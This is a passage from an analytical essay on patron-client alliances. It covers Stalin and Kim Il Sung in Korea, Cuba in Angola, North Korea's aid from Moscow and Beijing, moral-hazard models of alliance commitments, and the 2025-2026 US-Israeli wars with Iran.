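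Kim's persistence was rewarded within a year or so, but much had changed by then. American troops had left South Korea, the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, and the communists had won the civil war in China. Weathersby argues that Stalin approved the attack because he now thought the United States was unlikely to intervene. Stalin also limited his risk by telling Kim that Soviet troops would not fight and that he should turn to Mao if he got into trouble. A historian whose book was reviewed in The New York Review of Books likewise concludes that Stalin was reluctant at first and agreed only when it was clear that the Chinese would take the initiative and the responsibility.

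The plan was Kim's, and there is little sign that Stalin would have started a war in Korea without him. Stalin decided when the war could begin, and he could have stopped it, because the North Korean army depended on Soviet tanks, aircraft and advisers. Kim's request kept the possibility open until Stalin's calculations favoured it. Kim's remark about Mao may have helped, since Stalin did not want Asian communists to look to Beijing for leadership, a rivalry that Kim would exploit much more after 1953. But Stalin's situation had changed so much that it is hard to credit Kim's pressure with changing his mind.

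Korea supports Smith's argument in one respect, because a junior ally proposed the war, and the war did more than almost any other event to turn the Cold War into a worldwide military contest. But it is a poor example of leverage, because Stalin agreed only to what he had come to think was safe.

### Cuba in Angola

Fidel Castro sent Cuban soldiers to Angola in 1975 without waiting for Soviet permission. Portugal was preparing to leave the country that November, and three Angolan movements were fighting to succeed it. The Soviet Union and Cuba supported the MPLA, which held the capital, Luanda, while the United States, Zaire and South Africa supported its rivals. Piero Gleijeses, a historian who gained rare access to Cuban archives, writes in *Conflicting Missions* (2002) that Castro asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in August for help in sending the soldiers. Brezhnev declined because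 he wanted to preserve détente, the easing of relations with the United States, and to reach a new agreement on nuclear arms.

In October South African troops invaded Angola and advanced quickly towards Luanda. On 4 November Castro decided to send troops, and according to Gleijeses he did not consult Moscow first. The first soldiers flew in ageing Cuban airliners, and others followed by ship. The Soviet Union began to help with the airlift only in January 1976. By the spring Cuba had about 36,000 soldiers in Angola, the South Africans had withdrawn and the MPLA was in power.

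Gleijeses depended on records that the Cuban government let him see, and Castro had good reason to want historians to think he acted independently. But Anatoly Dobrynin, then the Soviet ambassador in Washington, also wrote in his memoirs that the Cubans had sent their troops on their own initiative. It would be odd for a Soviet diplomat to concede this if Moscow had planned the operation.

Of these three clients, Castro came closest to causing a superpower's policy. Brezhnev refused to back a Cuban expedition in August, but by January Soviet aircraft were carrying Cuban soldiers to Luanda. South Africa had invaded in between, so Castro's pressure was not the only reason for the change. But if Castro had not sent his army first, Brezhnev would have had no expedition to support. Soviet help still mattered greatly, because the MPLA was already fighting with Soviet weapons and Cuba's economy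 relied on Soviet trade and subsidies.

Castro could present Moscow with a fait accompli in Angola because he had a willing army and enough transport to get the first units there. Ulbricht could not safely have sealed off West Berlin without Soviet divisions behind him, and Kim could not have invaded South Korea without Soviet equipment. All three leaders cared intensely about their goals, so the difference is better explained by Habeeb's point that a weak state gains from being able to bring about an outcome by itself.

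Cuba's intervention in Angola hurt Moscow's relations with Washington. American officials assumed that the Cubans were acting for the Soviet Union, and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger treated Angola as a test of whether Moscow took détente seriously. In March 1976, while fighting for the Republican nomination, President Gerald Ford announced that he would no longer use the word "détente".

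## How did North Korea draw aid from both Moscow and Beijing?

Ulbricht annoyed Khrushchev by sending a delegation to Beijing in 1961, but East Germany was full of Soviet troops and could hardly have changed sides. North Korea was better placed because it bordered both the Soviet Union and China, and neither had an army there after 1958. The archives only partly support a Korea Times column that calls North Korea's policy "blackmail" and claims that Pyongyang switched to the other communist power if one refused it enough aid or technology.

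### What the threat requires

A client that threatens to change sides relies on its patron's fear of losing it to a rival. The threat works only if the two patrons are rivals, since friendly patrons can coordinate and refuse together. Each must value the client, or at least want to keep it from the other. The client's government must be hard for either to replace, because a patron that can install a more obedient one does not need to make concessions. Both must also believe that the client's rulers could accept either of them as a patron. Rhee could not have used this threat, because nobody would have believed that he would join the Communists.

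Even when all this holds, the aid a client can get is limited. Suppose Moscow would give at most 100 units of aid for a client's loyalty and Beijing at most 60. Moscow needs to offer only slightly more than 60, so the client's gain depends on how much the less eager or poorer patron would give. The client may therefore gain more from a mild rivalry, in which neither patron insists on exclusive loyalty and it can take aid from both, than from an open break.

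### Who gave what

Charles Armstrong's *Tyranny of the Weak* (2013) is the best-known account of North Korea manipulating its stronger allies, but it is no longer safe to rely on. Columbia University found that Armstrong had plagiarised parts of it, according to Inside Higher Ed, and the publisher took it out of print. The historian Balázs Szalontai, who had accused him of plagiarism, said that many of the Russian and East German documents cited in Armstrong's notes did not exist. Sino-NK's *A Roundtable Review of Charles Armstrong's Tyranny of the Weak* (2013) praised the book, but its editors now send readers to Szalontai's work instead.

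The figures below for the years up to 1959 come from Shen and Xia's *China and the Post-War Reconstruction of North Korea, 1953-1961* (2012), which draws on Chinese archives. The 1960 figures come from a contemporary report in *Time*, and the 1965 figures from Shui's *From 'Pro-China' to 'Pro-Soviet'* (2026), a study of North Korea's change of direction in 1964–65.

| Year | Moscow | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
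| 1953 | Aid of $250 million | A gift of $400 million for 1954–57, and cancellation of $362.5 million in war debt |
| 1956 | A grant of $75 million, and cancellation of $142.5 million in debt | Refusal of an extra $25 million |
| 1957 | Extra goods and wheat, then refusal to extend a $60 million loan | A favourable trade agreement. China later forgave $62 million in trade deficits for 1957–60 |
| 1958–59 | Equipment and technical help worth $125 million | A promise of a million tons of coke and as much cotton as North Korea needed |
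| 1960 | Waiver of a $190 million loan, and deferral of $35 million | A loan of $105 million |
| 1965 | Free military aid worth 150 million roubles | No comparable offer |

Eastern Europe also gave a great deal of aid. Shen and Xia repeat a breakdown from an earlier article by Armstrong that attributes 37.8 per cent of reconstruction aid to Eastern Europe, 33.3 per cent to the Soviet Union and 29.4 per cent to China. With half a per cent from Mongolia and North Vietnam, the shares add up to 101 per cent, so they are only a rough guide.

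North Korea received its largest gifts before Moscow and Beijing fell out. Country Studies' *Economic Assistance* reports that aid made up a third of the country's national revenue in 1954 and less than 3 per cent in 1960, when the quarrel was coming into the open. Some scholars explain China's generosity in 1953 as competition with Moscow, but Shen and Xia disagree, because China then relied on Soviet help for its own reconstruction. They think Mao wanted to repair relations with Kim Il Sung, which had suffered while Chinese generals were running the war in Korea.

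Kim also learned early that he could satisfy donors for a while and then return to his old policies. In the Wilson Center's *Files Show a Stubborn North Korea*, Szalontai says the government seized grain from peasants against Soviet advice, and famine followed in 1955. Kim went to Moscow for food, got it and changed his farm policy. A few years later, he resumed the seizures.

### The intervention of 1956

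In August 1956 several senior members of the ruling Korean Workers' Party challenged Kim at a Central Committee meeting, and he purged them. Some had close ties to the Chinese party, and several fled to China.

Anastas Mikoyan, a Soviet deputy premier, discussed the purge with Mao in Beijing for four hours on 18 September. In *Telegram from A. Mikoyan to the CPSU Central Committee* (1956), he reported telling the Chinese that the Korean party was in an "unhealthy situation". According to the Wilson Center's *Record of a Meeting between the Soviet and Chinese Delegations* (1956), Mao admitted that the Koreans might not listen. Moscow and Beijing still sent a joint delegation to Pyongyang, led by Mikoyan and Peng Dehuai, who had commanded the Chinese forces in the Korean War.

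Kim had no rival patron, and he gave way. The Wilson Center's *Record of a Meeting between the Sino-Soviet Delegation* (1956) shows both visitors pressing him to reconsider and his colleague Choe Yong-geon offering to return the purged men to the Central Committee, though not necessarily to their old jobs. The party then revoked its August resolution.

But after the visitors left, Kim's men still ran the police and the army. According to a diplomatic record held by the Wilson Center, one Pyongyang official lost his party membership after speaking up for the restored members. The Chinese embassy heard a rumour that Kim Chang-man, a supporter of Kim Il Sung, had told the opposition that its efforts were useless because "we have an MVD [interior ministry] and army". By late 1958 no group in the party could challenge Kim Il Sung.

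China still had fifteen divisions in North Korea, and in November 1956 Mao told the Soviet ambassador that he could use them "to help Kim Il Sung correct his mistakes". He compared Kim to Tito, who had taken Yugoslavia out of the Soviet bloc, and to Imre Nagy, whose government Soviet troops had just crushed in Hungary. Instead of using the troops, Mao held back aid. China turned down North Korea's request for $25 million and at first agreed to supply only 90,000 of the 200,000 tons of grain that Pyongyang wanted.

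Kim assured the Soviet ambassador that North Korea had "no other political line" besides friendship with Moscow. In February 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to send more goods, including 40,000 tons of wheat, and to buy calcium carbide it did not need. By July the Soviet Union had lost patience, and Khrushchev said that Kim should pay his debts and that Soviet policy was "to calculate the economic accounts". Two months later, a North Korean delegation went to Beijing and got almost everything it needed.

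Kim had told the Soviet ambassador beforehand that he meant to ask China for less than in the past, and the result surprised his officials. Shen and Xia attribute China's change of attitude to Mao, who now wanted to lead the communist world alongside the Soviets and needed to appear magnanimous. Moscow and Beijing were therefore rivals for prestige, but Kim had done little to play them off against each other.

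Mao went further in November 1957, when he apologised to Kim for the intervention and asked him to take back the officials who had fled. Kim said he no longer wanted them. Mao promised never to use the exiles against Kim. Early the next year, China moved fifteen of them to inland provinces, kept them under surveillance and imprisoned some, though it would have needed people like them if it wanted to replace Kim.

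Mao also offered to withdraw the Chinese troops, and they had all left by the end of 1958. Sino-NK's *Reinterpreting the Withdrawal of Chinese Troops from North Korea, 1956-1958* (2016) describes documents showing that the decision was largely Mao's, though historians have often treated the withdrawal as a victory for Kim's growing independence. Shen and Xia add that Kim was taken aback when he heard of the decision. China had its own reasons to withdraw, including its soldiers' bad behaviour and a wish to look better than Moscow did after Hungary. The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence of leverage, but it made future leverage possible because replacing Kim would now have required an invasion.

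### Two treaties in five days

The best evidence that Moscow and Beijing openly competed to give aid comes from 1960. *Time* reported that Beijing announced its $105 million loan in the month that marked ten years since China entered the Korean War, and that Moscow soon "riposted" by writing off a larger sum. The article *North Korean Economic Development and the Evolution of the North Korean-Soviet Alliance* concludes that by the early 1960s the Soviet Union was giving aid to keep North Korea in its orbit.

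Kim signed a treaty of friendship, cooperation and mutual assistance in Moscow on 6 July 1961 and another in Beijing on 11 July. Each patron promised to help if North Korea came under attack. The Soviet treaty, as printed in The World and Japan Database (1961), ran for ten years and then renewed every five years unless one side gave a year's notice. The Chinese treaty, published in Peking Review (1961), stays in force until both governments agree to change or end it.

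Moscow and Beijing had reasons to reassure Kim that did not depend on their quarrel, so the second treaty was not necessarily a bid against the first. A military coup had brought a strongly anti-Communist government to power in Seoul in May 1961. Kim had also been discussing a treaty with the Soviets since at least June 1960 (Tkachenko 2000, *Excerpts from V.P. Tkachenko 'The Korean Peninsula and Russia's Interests'*). A report from the time in the Wilson Center's archive describes the Soviet treaty as part of an effort to bring all the Asian communist states into agreement, and places China's foreign minister in Moscow during Kim's visit.

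### The cost of taking sides

Kim then leaned towards China. In 1963 his government took Beijing's side in its border dispute with India and attacked the treaty between Moscow, Washington and London to limit nuclear tests. But it kept asking the Soviets for supplies.

This time the Soviets retaliated against Kim Il Sung. They had stopped free military aid after 1962. According to Shui, they then became stricter about the quality of North Korean goods, ended a logging contract early and, by Pyongyang's account, refused to supply fuel. In February 1964 Khrushchev told the North Korean ambassador that relations would improve if Pyongyang freed itself from Chinese influence. When the ambassador complained about the lack of aid, Khrushchev replied that North Korea had taken aid for ten years and claimed every success as its own.

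China could not make up for the shortfall in Soviet aid. In September 1964 Kim told a Chinese delegation that North Korea had lost 300,000 to 400,000 tons of food to typhoons and that Moscow had not answered his request for power station equipment. Shui reads this as an indirect appeal for more Chinese aid. Beijing had much less to give than Moscow, and it had never promised to send its own army if war broke out in Korea again.

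After Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964, Kim sent a delegation to sound out the new leaders, and in February 1965 Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin came to Pyongyang. Kim, who had boasted in 1962 that his country could build socialism without aid, admitted to Kosygin that it had completed less than half of its Seven-Year Plan after more than four years. Kim also asked for air defences for his industrial cities. Kosygin did not immediately promise weapons, but three months later Moscow restored free military aid, and in 1966 it postponed North Korea's debts without interest.

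Shui thinks the Sino-Soviet split reduced Kim's freedom, because both powers demanded that he take a side and he could no longer profit from both at once. Other scholars have argued that it gave him more freedom. The evidence for 1963 and 1964 fits Shui's view better than the idea that Kim blackmailed his patrons. He lost nearly three years of free Soviet arms by tilting toward China, which gave him no equivalent.

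Kim Il Sung managed the return to the Soviet side skilfully. He told Kosygin that he had only ever opposed Khrushchev's party, not the Soviet people, which let both sides blame Khrushchev, who had since been ousted. He also hid the change from Beijing. North Korea's ambassador there said that Kosygin had twice asked to come, and the Chinese heard that the talks had gone badly. Moscow may have given more aid in 1965 to win back a client it had nearly lost, but this can't be proved, since the new Soviet leaders might have restored the aid anyway.

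Kim was on poor terms with Beijing when his navy seized the *Pueblo* in January 1968. During the Cultural Revolution, Chinese Red Guards had denounced him as a revisionist. He had not consulted Moscow about the seizure, yet he soon asked it for help under their 1961 treaty if war came. The historian Sergey Radchenko, using Russian records, shows that Brezhnev was annoyed and told Kim's defence minister that the treaty was purely defensive. Moscow supported North Korea in public while urging it to settle. Kim held the crew for eleven months and released them after an American general publicly disowned an apology and then signed it.

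Khrushchev had cut off aid to North Korea, but his successors did not. China was hostile to both Moscow and Pyongyang, so Kim could not easily have changed sides that winter, and a threat to leave is unlikely to explain Soviet restraint. The Soviets more probably feared losing influence over a leader who might start a war. By 1970 Kim had made up with Beijing and was taking help from both again.

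### Was it rivalry or strategy?

Suhrke's comparison of the two Korean alliances, in *Gratuity or Tyranny*, helps test whether competition between patrons brought in more aid, because South Korea had one patron and North Korea had two. The North did not do better. Washington promised the South about $700 million for 1954 alone, while *Time* put total aid to the North by late 1960 at $750 million from the Soviet Union and $500 million from China. These figures are not strictly comparable, since the American sum included military aid and the South had more than twice as many people. But they suggest that one patron afraid of losing a client to its enemy can be as generous as two patrons competing with each other.

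Suhrke called her section on North Korea "rather inconclusive" because so little information was available. Her 1973 account of the 1956 mission to Pyongyang relied on a defector's report that some scholars doubted, but the Russian documents have since confirmed that the mission took place.

The clearer difference is that North Korea was safer from its patrons than South Korea was from the United States. In 1953 the Americans had planned for a military government in Seoul. Suhrke notes that in 1960 they expressed sympathy with the student uprising against Rhee, which may have helped persuade him to resign. In 1970 President Nixon told Park Chung Hee, by then South Korea's president, that cuts in American troops were not open to negotiation. Park had no other patron to turn to. After 1956 neither Moscow nor Beijing tried again to change the leadership in Pyongyang, and each knew that an attempt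 might drive North Korea to the other's side.

Sino-Soviet rivalry probably explains Kim's independence better than it explains the aid he received, and his own strategy mattered most in 1956–58, when he removed the people through whom either patron might have replaced him. *The two superpowers in China's alliance policy toward North Korea*, a dissertation covering 1969 to 1989, finds that even in this later period neither the rivalry nor North Korea's balancing is enough to explain what Beijing did.

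### After the rivalry ended

The National Committee on North Korea's *North Korea's Relations with Russia* explains that Soviet support lost its rationale once Mikhail Gorbachev decided that the United States was no longer a mortal threat. He refused Kim's requests for new military aid after 1988, and in 1989 he repaired relations with China, so Kim no longer had two rival patrons to play against each other. Both powers soon recognised South Korea, which had become a much more attractive trading partner, and Russia let the 1961 treaty lapse in the 1990s.

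Russia's war in Ukraine brought Moscow and Pyongyang closer again. In June 2024 Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un, Kim Il Sung's grandson, signed a treaty whose fourth article, according to NK News, effectively restores their countries' 1961 alliance. That autumn North Korea sent soldiers to help drive Ukrainian forces out of Russia's Kursk region. South Korean intelligence put the first contingent at about 11,000, and Russia and North Korea confirmed the deployment in April 2025.

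Russia needed shells and soldiers, and Kim had them to sell. In Snyder's terms, Russia had come to depend directly on North Korea. This explains the bargain better than a threat to change sides does, because Russia and China are now close partners. South Korea made a similar bargain in the 1960s, when it sent troops to Vietnam in return for American money and equipment.

China's public response has been restrained. Its spokesmen called the relationship between Moscow and Pyongyang a matter for two sovereign states, and in September 2025 Xi Jinping invited Kim to stand beside him and Putin at a military parade in Beijing. On 11 July 2026, the 65th anniversary of the Chinese treaty, Xi and Kim exchanged congratulations, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Xi may be trying to keep Kim from relying too much on Moscow, but anniversary messages are easy to send and don't show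 that Beijing has offered more aid. China still accounts for most of North Korea's trade. If the fighting in Ukraine ends and Russia needs fewer shells and soldiers, Kim will have less to sell to Moscow.

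## Does protection make clients reckless, and how often do they drag patrons into war?

Rhee openly used the risk of war to threaten his own patron. A client can also bring on a war without threatening its patron. Kim Il Sung seized the *Pueblo* without consulting Moscow and then asked for help under their treaty. A patron's protection can lead a client to take a gamble it would otherwise refuse, a problem known as moral hazard.

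### A gamble with and without a patron

Suppose a client can provoke a crisis with its neighbour and has an even chance of winning something worth 10. If it fails, it loses 30 when it is alone but only 5 when its patron steps in. Alone, the client would lose 10 on average (half of 10, minus half of 30), so it leaves its neighbour in peace. If it is certain of support, it gains 2.5 on average and takes the gamble. If the patron loses 15 by stepping in, its average loss from the gamble is 7.5.

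When the client is unsure of the patron's support, the value of the gamble is −10 + 12.5*q*, where *q* is the probability it gives to that support. The gamble breaks even when *q* is 0.8, so a client that thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of rescue will still decline it. The argument for strategic ambiguity is that a patron can protect its client most of the time and still restrain it, provided it leaves enough doubt.

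| Support the client expects | Value of the gamble if winning is worth 10 | Value if winning is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | −5 |
| 50 per cent | −3.75 | 1.25 |
| 80 per cent | 0 | 5 |
| Certain | 2.5 | 7.5 |

The last column shows a weakness of the method. A client that cares twice as much about winning breaks even at 40 per cent, so the doubt that restrains one client may not restrain another.

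The patron also has to deter an enemy. Suppose the client acts recklessly only if it thinks the chance of intervention is above 80 per cent, and the enemy attacks only if it thinks the chance is below 50 per cent. Any shared estimate between 50 and 80 per cent then restrains both. But if the enemy holds back only when intervention is at least 90 per cent likely, no shared estimate restrains both. *The Patron's Dilemma* (Mehta 2023) describes this problem for nuclear guarantees.

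The outbreak of the First World War shows what can go wrong when promises are too firm or too vague. Germany promised Austria-Hungary unconditional support against Serbia, the so-called blank cheque, and Austria-Hungary went to war. Benson recounts in *Constructing International Security* that Britain's foreign minister, Sir Edward Grey, would neither promise Germany neutrality nor give France and Russia a firm guarantee, and that critics have blamed his vagueness for the war ever since.

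### When a bolder ally keeps the peace

The example leaves out the neighbour's reaction. A neighbour that knows the client will fight may decide not to provoke it. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013) model this possibility in *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*. Two states can promise each other aid, which they give only if there is a war. A challenger may then threaten one of them, without knowing how bad that state would find a war. The threatened state can concede or fight.

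Let *x* be what the threatened state loses by conceding, *p* the challenger's chance of winning a war, *c* the state's own cost of fighting and *y* the promised aid. The state fights if

c ≤ x − p + y

More aid therefore makes the client willing to accept heavier losses in a war. This is the same moral hazard as in the gamble, but here it can prevent a war.

Suppose conceding would cost the state 0.5, the challenger would win one war in five, and the state's cost of fighting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Without aid, the state fights only if its cost is below 0.3, so it concedes 70 per cent of the time. If a war costs the challenger 0.4, it would lose 0.2 on average by fighting, but it still gains 0.29 on average by making a threat because the state will probably concede. Now suppose an ally promises aid worth 0.7. The state will then fight whatever its cost, and the challenger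 would lose on average if it made a threat, so it makes none and the ally never has to provide the aid.

The result reverses if war costs the challenger only 0.1. The challenger then gains from attacking even if it is sure the state will fight, so no amount of aid deters it. Without aid, a state with a fighting cost of 0.9 would concede and keep 0.5. With aid, it fights and ends up with 0.6, but its ally loses 0.7, so together they are 0.6 worse off. Benson and colleagues prove that two states in this position will not sign an alliance. They call a state "large" if an alliance can deter its challenger and "small" if it cannot, though this depends as much on the challenger's prospects as on the state's size.

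If an alliance can deter attacks on only one of its two members, that state compensates the other for joining. When the large state is the one protected, the small state will never have to honour its promise of aid, because nobody will attack its ally. In return it receives a promise that the large state may have to honour, because the small state is still exposed to attack.

The model assumes that allies keep their promises and that the challenger always moves first, so it covers a client that resists a demand but not one that starts a fight. Protection makes both kinds of client bolder, which may prevent a war in the first case but makes one more likely in the second.

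### What the statistics show

Studies of treaties support the distinction between resisting and attacking. Leeds (2003) sorted alliances by what they obliged their members to do, then examined pairs of states year by year from 1816 to 1944 to see which states started military disputes. States were less likely to become targets if an ally had pledged to defend them, and more likely to start a dispute if an ally had promised to join their attack or an outside power had promised to stay neutral. Benson and two co-authors (2013) studied the protected states themselves, and their results suggest that the danger comes from allies that want to change the status quo and whose partners would support them no matter who started the fight.

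Narang and Mehta (2019), in *The Unforeseen Consequences of Extended Deterrence*, found no evidence that a nuclear patron's promise to defend a client increased the risk of war, or even of lower-level violence between the client and its opponent. They used data on crises from 1950 to 2000 to compare how often states started and escalated crises with and without such a promise. But the states that faced protected clients made more policy concessions to them, apparently to avoid a damaging fight.

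If that is right, counting wars will miss much of the effect of moral hazard. A client can use its patron's strength to win a border dispute or a trade quarrel without fighting, and the patron may hardly notice. This fits a prediction in *Evidence of Moral Hazard in Military Alliances* (Benson, 2012) that leaders bargain more aggressively when they expect a defender's help. It also resembles Iceland's success in the Cod Wars, where a third country gave up most of what Iceland gained.

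### The clients that patrons turn away

All these results are hard to interpret because patrons choose whom to protect. Suppose protection doubles the rate at which any client starts fights, from 20 to 40 per cent of years for reckless clients and from 2 to 4 per cent for calm ones. A sensible patron protects only the calm ones. The records then show protected states starting fights in 4 per cent of years and unprotected ones in 20 per cent. Protection appears to make states more peaceful, even though it has doubled the rate at which protected states start fights.

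Patrons do behave somewhat like this, as the American limits on the treaties with Rhee and Chiang suggest. Benson (2012) argues in *A Theory of Commitment Design* that defenders choose among types of commitment, based on factors such as relative strength, to deter an attacker without emboldening their own ally too much. A low rate of trouble among existing allies is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a patron gave a firm guarantee to a state it had so far kept at a distance.

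Statistics can also overstate how often alliances cause wars, because states that expect a war look for allies. Campbell (2019), in *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances*, tried to correct for this by jointly estimating whether a threatened state has a relevant defensive ally and whether the challenger starts a dispute. The method allows unmeasurable influences, such as the challenger's intentions, to affect both. With this correction, Campbell found that alliances neither deterred nor provoked aggression.

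This contradicts Leeds and most later work, so it needs strong support. The method requires a factor that makes an alliance more likely but does not otherwise affect whether a dispute breaks out. Such factors are hard to find in international politics, since almost anything that draws two states together also changes how their enemies see them. Campbell's result is a good reason to distrust confident estimates in either direction, but it does not establish that alliances have no effect.

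### Counting American wars

In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, Beckley (2015) examined whether alliances had caused the United States to take part in its military conflicts between 1948 and 2010. He found some sign of this in 18 of 188 disputes, all from five conflicts: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Even in these, he found that Washington had other reasons to act or carefully limited its help. In at least four cases allies kept the United States from escalating, and in seven the United States broke a commitment, restrained an ally or did both. American leaders often wanted to fight and had to talk their allies into it. Beckley blames this on the leaders' own habit of exaggerating threats, which the political scientist Richard Betts calls "self-entrapment".

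In 2011, Tongfi Kim gave a reason to expect few cases of entrapment. He counted a conflict as entrapment only if the ally had adopted a risky or aggressive policy that the alliance agreement did not cover, and the other state joined in against its own interests. Most defence treaties promise help only against an attack, so an ally that starts a fight has no claim to help under them. A strong state can usually insist on such terms.

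Lind (2016) argues in *Article Review 52* that Beckley's definition of entanglement leaves out much of the problem. Beckley looked for wars in which an alliance made American leaders depart from the national interest. But if leaders come to see keeping an alliance as a vital interest, a war fought to reassure allies will look like a war of choice. Beckley found officials arguing that the United States must fight in Vietnam to keep its credibility with Japan and NATO, but he set this evidence aside because those allies did not want the war. Lind thinks alliances entangle patrons through exactly this concern for credibility.

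She also points out that he closely examined only the 18 suspicious disputes and not the other 170, which include the Korean War. He also missed evidence that would support his thesis. Because he studied only disputes in which the United States took part, he could not count the times an ally went to war and Washington stayed out.

Counting each dispute once also gives a brief naval incident the same weight as a long war. Five conflicts in more than sixty years is a low rate, but one of them was Vietnam. Beckley's list leaves out the 1958 Quemoy crisis, in which American commanders planned for nuclear strikes. For a patron deciding whether to give a guarantee, a small chance of a disastrous war may matter more than the average.

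### Israel and the Iran wars

Kim's explanation depends on treaties that limit what the patron has promised, and the United States has no mutual defence treaty with Israel. Washington therefore has no legal duty to fight for Israel, but there is also no treaty text specifying which wars Israel would have to fight without American help.

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States joined the twelve-day war. The Strategist reports that several scholars, including Jonathan Kirshner and Daryl Press, thought Israel had dragged the United States in. Erboğa (2026), in *Orta Doğu'da Karmaşık İttifaklar ve Sürüklenme*, a Turkish study of the war, asks why the United States fought for Israel but Russia did not fight for Iran. He attributes the difference to the structure of international power and the legal basis of each alliance. Russia had avoided promising to defend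 Iran, but the United States had not signed a promise to defend Israel either, so the legal basis explains Russia's conduct better than America's.

Israel and the United States attacked Iran together on 28 February 2026, and Israeli airstrikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. On 2 March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters, "We knew that there was going to be an Israeli action". He said that Iran would have responded by attacking American forces, and that those forces would have suffered more casualties if they had not struck first.

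Jan (2026), in *A Blank Check for Israel and the War with Iran*, treats this as a case of what Snyder called entrapment, described by the trapped government itself. According to a *Washington Post* report she cites, congressional leaders heard from Rubio three days before the war. They debated whether to strike with Israel or wait until Iran hit back at American troops. Jan argues that a patron that supports a client unconditionally lets the client decide when there will be a crisis. She does not claim that Israel tricked or lobbied Washington into war.

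She contrasts this with 1956, when Eisenhower forced Israel to withdraw from the Sinai by threatening to cut its aid. In her account, American support became nearly automatic after Nixon's airlift of 1973, and Israel learned from the strikes Trump ordered on Iran in June 2025 that this support had no upper limit. She offers Taiwan as the opposite case, because it cannot be sure of American help and so does not declare independence.

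House Speaker Mike Johnson also said that Israel "was determined to act with or without the U.S.," according to JTA, a Jewish news agency. The *New York Times* reported that before the war Trump had given Tucker Carlson, a commentator who opposed an attack, the impression that the president had no choice but to join Israel.

### The case that Washington chose the war

The same day, Rubio denied that Israel had forced the United States to strike. He said that within a year or 18 months Iran would have so many missiles and drones that nobody could act against it, and that "this had to happen no matter what". Trump said he had decided after talks with Iran failed in Geneva on the Thursday before the war, when he learned that Iran was still trying to make nuclear weapons at a new site. When a reporter asked him on 3 March whether Israel had forced his hand, he replied, "I might have forced their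 hand" (Jewish Insider, *Trump, Rubio push back on narrative*, 2026). Rubio added that Israel's plans explained the timing of the operation and why it was joint, but that Trump had already decided to act.

None of these statements is good evidence on its own. Rubio's first remark gave an embarrassing reason for the war, which makes it more believable. But Trump had an obvious motive for telling Carlson that he had no choice. Rubio qualified his remark in the same conversation with reporters, while Trump's denial came the next day, after the remark had caused an uproar on both left and right.

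Trump's behaviour in June 2025 is more useful evidence. The German Marshall Fund's *The US-Israeli War Alliance Under Pressure* notes that he told Benjamin Netanyahu the fight was over while Israeli jets were already flying to more targets in Iran. A president who could stop Israel in the middle of a war could probably have stopped it from starting one, unless he didn't want to accept the political consequences or didn't mind the result. Jan agrees that Washington has the means to restrain Israel and lacks only the will, so she and Trump's defenders disagree partly over whether not saying no counts as a choice.

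If Johnson was right that Israel would have attacked without American help, the alliance did not cause the attack, and the case is entanglement, not entrapment. But an Israeli government that planned to strike first and alone could still have been counting on American help once Iran retaliated. In the gambling example, it would be a client that puts the chance of support well above 80 per cent. During the war Israel reportedly warned Washington that it was running very short of ballistic missile interceptors, and the German Marshall Fund judges that Netanyahu could not continue the war without Trump.

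The evidence better supports the view that Israel influenced the date of the war than that it held a veto over American policy. Trump had bombed Iran eight months earlier and, by his own account, wanted to stop its nuclear work. It is unknown whether he would have attacked in 2026 without Israel's plans, and historians will have to wait years for the private records that might settle the question.

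### Who controlled the war afterwards

Israel had less say once the fighting began. Trump and Netanyahu had both called for regime change in Iran, but by 2 March Trump was describing narrower aims, such as destroying Iran's missiles and navy. A US official told Reuters that regime change was one of Israel's aims. Washington objected when Israel bombed Iranian fuel depots, because higher oil prices hurt Trump at home. After Israel struck the South Pars gas field, Trump said he had told Netanyahu to leave energy sites alone. The intense fighting ended after 40 days with a fragile ceasefire.

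In June the United States and Iran concluded a memorandum of understanding, and Israel had no part in the talks. Elliott Abrams, a former official in Trump's first administration, sets out Israel's complaints in *The Iran Deal Comes at a Cost to Israel* (Abrams, 2026). The memorandum lifted American sanctions on Iran, did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups such as Hezbollah, and put off serious discussion of its nuclear programme. It also called for an end to military operations in Lebanon, where Israel was fighting Hezbollah. In one poll 86 per cent of Israelis viewed it negatively. Abrams thinks the exclusion could have one advantage for Israel, which is less bound by terms it did not negotiate.

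The ceasefire between the United States and Iran then broke down. By early August, American forces had been striking bases, ports, bridges and airfields in Iran for nearly two weeks while Israel stayed out. *Everything depends on Trump* (Crissy, 2026) reports that the Americans had made clear they wanted Israel to stay out unless Iran attacked it directly. The Israeli government learned from a post by Trump that he had cancelled a major attack. Avishay Ben Sasson-Gordis, an Israeli security analyst, told Crissy that Israel could no longer act on its own against a serious developing threat because its operations depended on Trump's wishes.

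These strikes show that Washington would fight Iran without an Israeli plan to push it, which gives some support to the view that it chose the war in February. But they are weak evidence about that decision, because by August the United States was trying to reopen the Strait of Hormuz and protect bases that Iran was attacking, and the war had created both problems.

In late November Netanyahu was pressing for new strikes, reportedly against what Israel suspected were chemical weapons. The Daily Beast's *Trump Deals Brutal Blow to Desperate Ally* reports that Trump told Axios he had not approved them and that Israel should first settle who would govern the country. Opposition leader Gadi Eisenkot was trying to form a coalition that could remove Netanyahu, and one American official suggested that Netanyahu might be trying to draw Trump back into the war to strengthen his own position.

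A public refusal lowers the support a client can expect, which should restrain it, as in the gambling example, but only if the client believes the refusal. Two American officials told Axios that Trump meant what he said. In February, however, the day before the war with Iran began, he had said he was still undecided about attacking when he had already given the order. American forces were still under instructions to be ready for major operations, and an Israeli official said Israel was waiting for Washington's answer after Thanksgiving.

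## Why do patrons fear that abandoning one client will cost them the others?

Some American officials wanted to fight in Vietnam to keep their country's credibility with Japan and NATO. They believed that breaking one promise would cast doubt on the others. Even a client with little to offer can benefit from this belief if its patron thinks that more valuable states are watching how that client is treated.

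### Why one promise supports another

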